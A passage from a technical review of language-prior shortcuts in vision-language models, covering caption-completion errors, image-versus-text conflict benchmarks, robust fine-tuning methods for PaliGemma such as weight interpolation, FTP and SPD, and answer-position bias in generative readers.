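| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 | −1.61 | 95.7 | 91.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.17 | −3.01 | 97.7 | 89.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.08 | −3.71 | 92.6 | 90.5 |

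A stronger prior is associated with more errors in all five models, and greater coverage with fewer errors in all but Qwen2.5-VL. But prior strength does not measure how sure the model is of its guess. It is 0.97 whether the model, given only the text, assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "volleyball" and 0.02 to "soccer", or 0.03 and 0.001. When the text-only guess is right, prior strength is 0.5, normally its lowest value. The regression uses the same items for every model, so it probably includes many of these easy cases. They would produce a negative coefficient for prior strength even if the model used the image equally well on every item.

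To find where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues asked each model simpler questions about the same photographs: whether soccer is being played, whether the women are playing it, and whether the women are playing volleyball. They compared items where the model kept its wrong text-only guess with items where the image led it to correct the guess. Across four models, accuracy differed by an average of about 10 points on each of the first two kinds of question and 34 on the third. Part of that last difference comes from the test's design, because a model that has just completed the caption with "volleyball" is then asked almost the same question again. The right answer to the third kind is also "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" would lower accuracy on it.

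The last two columns of the table cover only items with noun answers for which the model got all these questions right. Even when the text made the wrong word at least 99 times as likely as the right one, the models completed about 90% or more of the captions correctly. Every model was less accurate than with weaker priors, but most of the differences could be due to chance. Gemma 3 12B, which has by far the most items (935), was only 1.8 points less accurate. A strong prior therefore seldom leads these models to the wrong word when they can correctly answer questions about the image.

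Fang and colleagues reworded captions to weaken the prior while keeping the visual details the same, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". The completion changed in some of these pairs. They selected the pairs to show that such cases exist, so their frequency can't be inferred from these pairs.

### Priors and misleading text

A VLM can also answer wrongly because the prompt contains a false statement. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (*VTK-Bench*, 2026) separate this from a language prior by using samples in which the image, the supplied text and common knowledge each imply a different answer. In one of their 300 samples, the usual number of objects is four, the text implies six and the image shows eight. In a second version, the text implies eight and the image shows six. The model chooses from three options, and its choice indicates which source it followed.

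Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with each source for seven of them:

| Model | Image (right answer) | Supplied text | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
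| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.2 | 13.7 | 52.1 |

All 11 models give answers that match the prior more often than answers that match the false text. Larger Qwen3-VL models follow the text much less often than smaller ones. The share of answers that match the prior falls more slowly, and not with every increase in size.

The figures for reliance on the prior are probably too high. The common-knowledge answer is always option A, so a model's habit of choosing A counts as reliance on the prior. Lu and colleagues swap only the other two options between versions, and they cite earlier findings that language models can prefer a label such as A whatever it stands for.

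Their screening doesn't remove this problem. Before the main test, a model must answer correctly when image, text and common knowledge all agree, and again from common knowledge alone. The right option is A both times, so a model that always chose A would pass. A model that never used the image could also pass. If a model that passes can't count the eight propellers in an image and answers four from common knowledge, the result is the same as if it had seen eight and ignored them.

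### Fine-tuning and several kinds of shift

With UpDn and BERT, the trade-off appears when a debiasing method lowers ID accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained model can also cause a trade-off if the model gains accuracy on the new task but loses earlier abilities. For example, *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that fine-tuning ResNet-50, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark by 42 points.

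VQA didn't follow this pattern when Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a generative VLM, on VQA v2 and tested it on nine other datasets in *FRAMES-VQA*. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Six of the test datasets are variants of VQA v2 with changes to the images, questions or answers ("near" OOD). The other three come from different sources and require reading text in images, interpreting poor-quality photographs or using outside knowledge ("far" OOD).

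| Training | VQA v2 (ID) | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE | Near OOD average | Far OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.42 | 54.29 | 30.68 | 45.70 | 20.10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29 | 86.21 | 71.73 | 75.08 | 37.77 |
| Weight interpolation | 71.36 | 70.89 | 48.74 | 63.27 | 33.91 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 81.41 | 64.14 | 72.29 | 41.95 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 87.27 | 73.52 | 75.88 | 38.91 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine shifted tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model keeps the same structure and loss as in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning for image classification usually adds a new output layer with a different loss. Learning the expected answer format probably helps too. LLaVA-7B scored 3.27% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% after training on a tenth of the data, and it is unlikely to have gained its visual ability during that training.

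The VQA-CP v2 scores aren't evidence of robustness to changed priors. VQA-CP v2 splits the VQA v2 data into new training and test sets, so a model that has trained on VQA v2 has probably seen many of the test questions with their answers. The answer priors change between training and test only for models that train on VQA-CP's own training set.

VQA-CE is a better test here because its counterexamples come only from the validation set. Accuracy on it is 24 points below ID accuracy before fine-tuning and 15 points below after. Some of the remaining gap may be because the VQA-CE questions are harder.

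Some of the ID scores also look doubtful. When Huang and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of VQA v2, they measured 95.80% on the validation questions. The best score in Ma and colleagues' survey is 86.0%, from PaLI-X, a much larger model.

### Interpolating the weights

Weight interpolation tries to recover lost abilities after fine-tuning by moving the weights part of the way back:

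θ(α) = θ_0 + α(θ_1 − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the pretrained weights and θ_1 is the fine-tuned weights. An α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model and an α of 0 the pretrained one. Interpolation produces a single model that needs no further training and is no slower to run. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method, WiSE-FT, in 2022. According to *MERGETUNE* (2026), this early work showed that interpolation can improve both ID and OOD accuracy.

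If the answer scores changed linearly with the weights, interpolation would average the two models' scores. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores "yellow" one point above "green" for a green banana, and the pretrained model scores "green" two points above "yellow". At α = 0.5, "green" is ahead by half a point, and the answer is right. But when the fine-tuned model is right and the pretrained model is wrong by a wider margin, the averaged scores give the wrong answer. Interpolation therefore helps only if the pretrained model already does well on the test where fine-tuning has lowered accuracy.

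A bird-recognition experiment in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) meets this condition. Its image-text model scored 91.1% on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and 71.6% on another bird dataset. Interpolation at α = 0.5 raised these scores to 91.5% and 82.3%.

PaliGemma doesn't meet the condition, since it was less accurate on every test before fine-tuning than after. Interpolation at α = 0.5 lowered its ID accuracy by 15 points and its average over the nine shifted tests from 62.64% to 53.48%. The largest loss, 23 points, was on VQA-CE, which contains questions where shortcuts give wrong answers. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), from largely the same research group, found similar losses when PaliGemma was fine-tuned to name objects in photographs and also tested on drawings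 and paintings. Accuracy fell from 92.57% to 80.57% on photographs and from 59.60% to 52.89% on the other images. Both papers report only α = 0.5 for PaliGemma, and a value closer to 1 might reduce accuracy less.

FTP and SPD instead limit how far the weights move during training. When a layer has moved a distance d from its pretrained weights and d is larger than the limit r, FTP multiplies the change by r/d. With d = 5 and r = 2, the factor is 0.4, the same as interpolation with α = 0.4 for that layer. The network can adapt to the limit as training continues, which it can't do after interpolation. SPD pulls back only selected layers, depending on whether the current gradient agrees with the direction in which each layer has already moved.

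FTP shows the clearest trade-off in the table, gaining 4.2 points on the far OOD tests and losing 4.5 points in distribution. It also loses 7.6 points on VQA-CE, so it seems to preserve knowledge from pretraining more than it prevents shortcuts. SPD improves all the averages slightly.

GQA-OOD tests a change in answer frequencies more directly. After fine-tuning on a tenth of GQA, PaliGemma scored 67.00% on GQA and 53.97% on GQA-OOD. It scored 66.80% and 54.04% when fine-tuned with SPD, and 64.97% and 53.15% with FTP. Neither method did much to improve accuracy under the kind of shift that most VQA debiasing research addresses.

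Example weights can also limit forgetting. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* gives easy examples more weight, the opposite of what debiasing weights do. On ResNet-50, adding this weighting to interpolation raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.65% to 78.29% but lowered accuracy on the new tasks from 81.38% to 73.80%. In VQA, the easy examples for a pretrained model would include many that it already answers correctly from its language prior, so the same weighting could strengthen that shortcut.

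### Answer position in generative readers

BERT's performance collapses after training on first-sentence answers partly because its outputs are positions in the passage. A generative reader instead writes its answer in words or parts of words. "Paris" can be a wrong answer in the fourth sentence of one passage and the right answer in the first sentence of another, so training should not lower the word's score in every passage.

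The model could still learn to copy only from the front of the passage, but training pushes it to do so less strongly if it already reads well. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the rest to candidates in later sentences, ignoring those sentences can lower the loss from 0.36 to almost zero. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.98, ignoring them can lower the loss by at most 0.02. A strong pretrained reader should therefore be less affected than BERT, but we can't estimate how much less from this argument.

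A prior over positions can still serve as a bias-only model. For each word, a developer can add up the prior probabilities of each place it occurs in the passage, then combine these totals with the reader's word probabilities through Bias Product. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages works without modification.

Language models are known to be sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options, but this doesn't show whether they are also sensitive to where an answer appears in a passage. Repeating Ko and colleagues' first-sentence experiment on SQuAD with a generative reader would test this directly.
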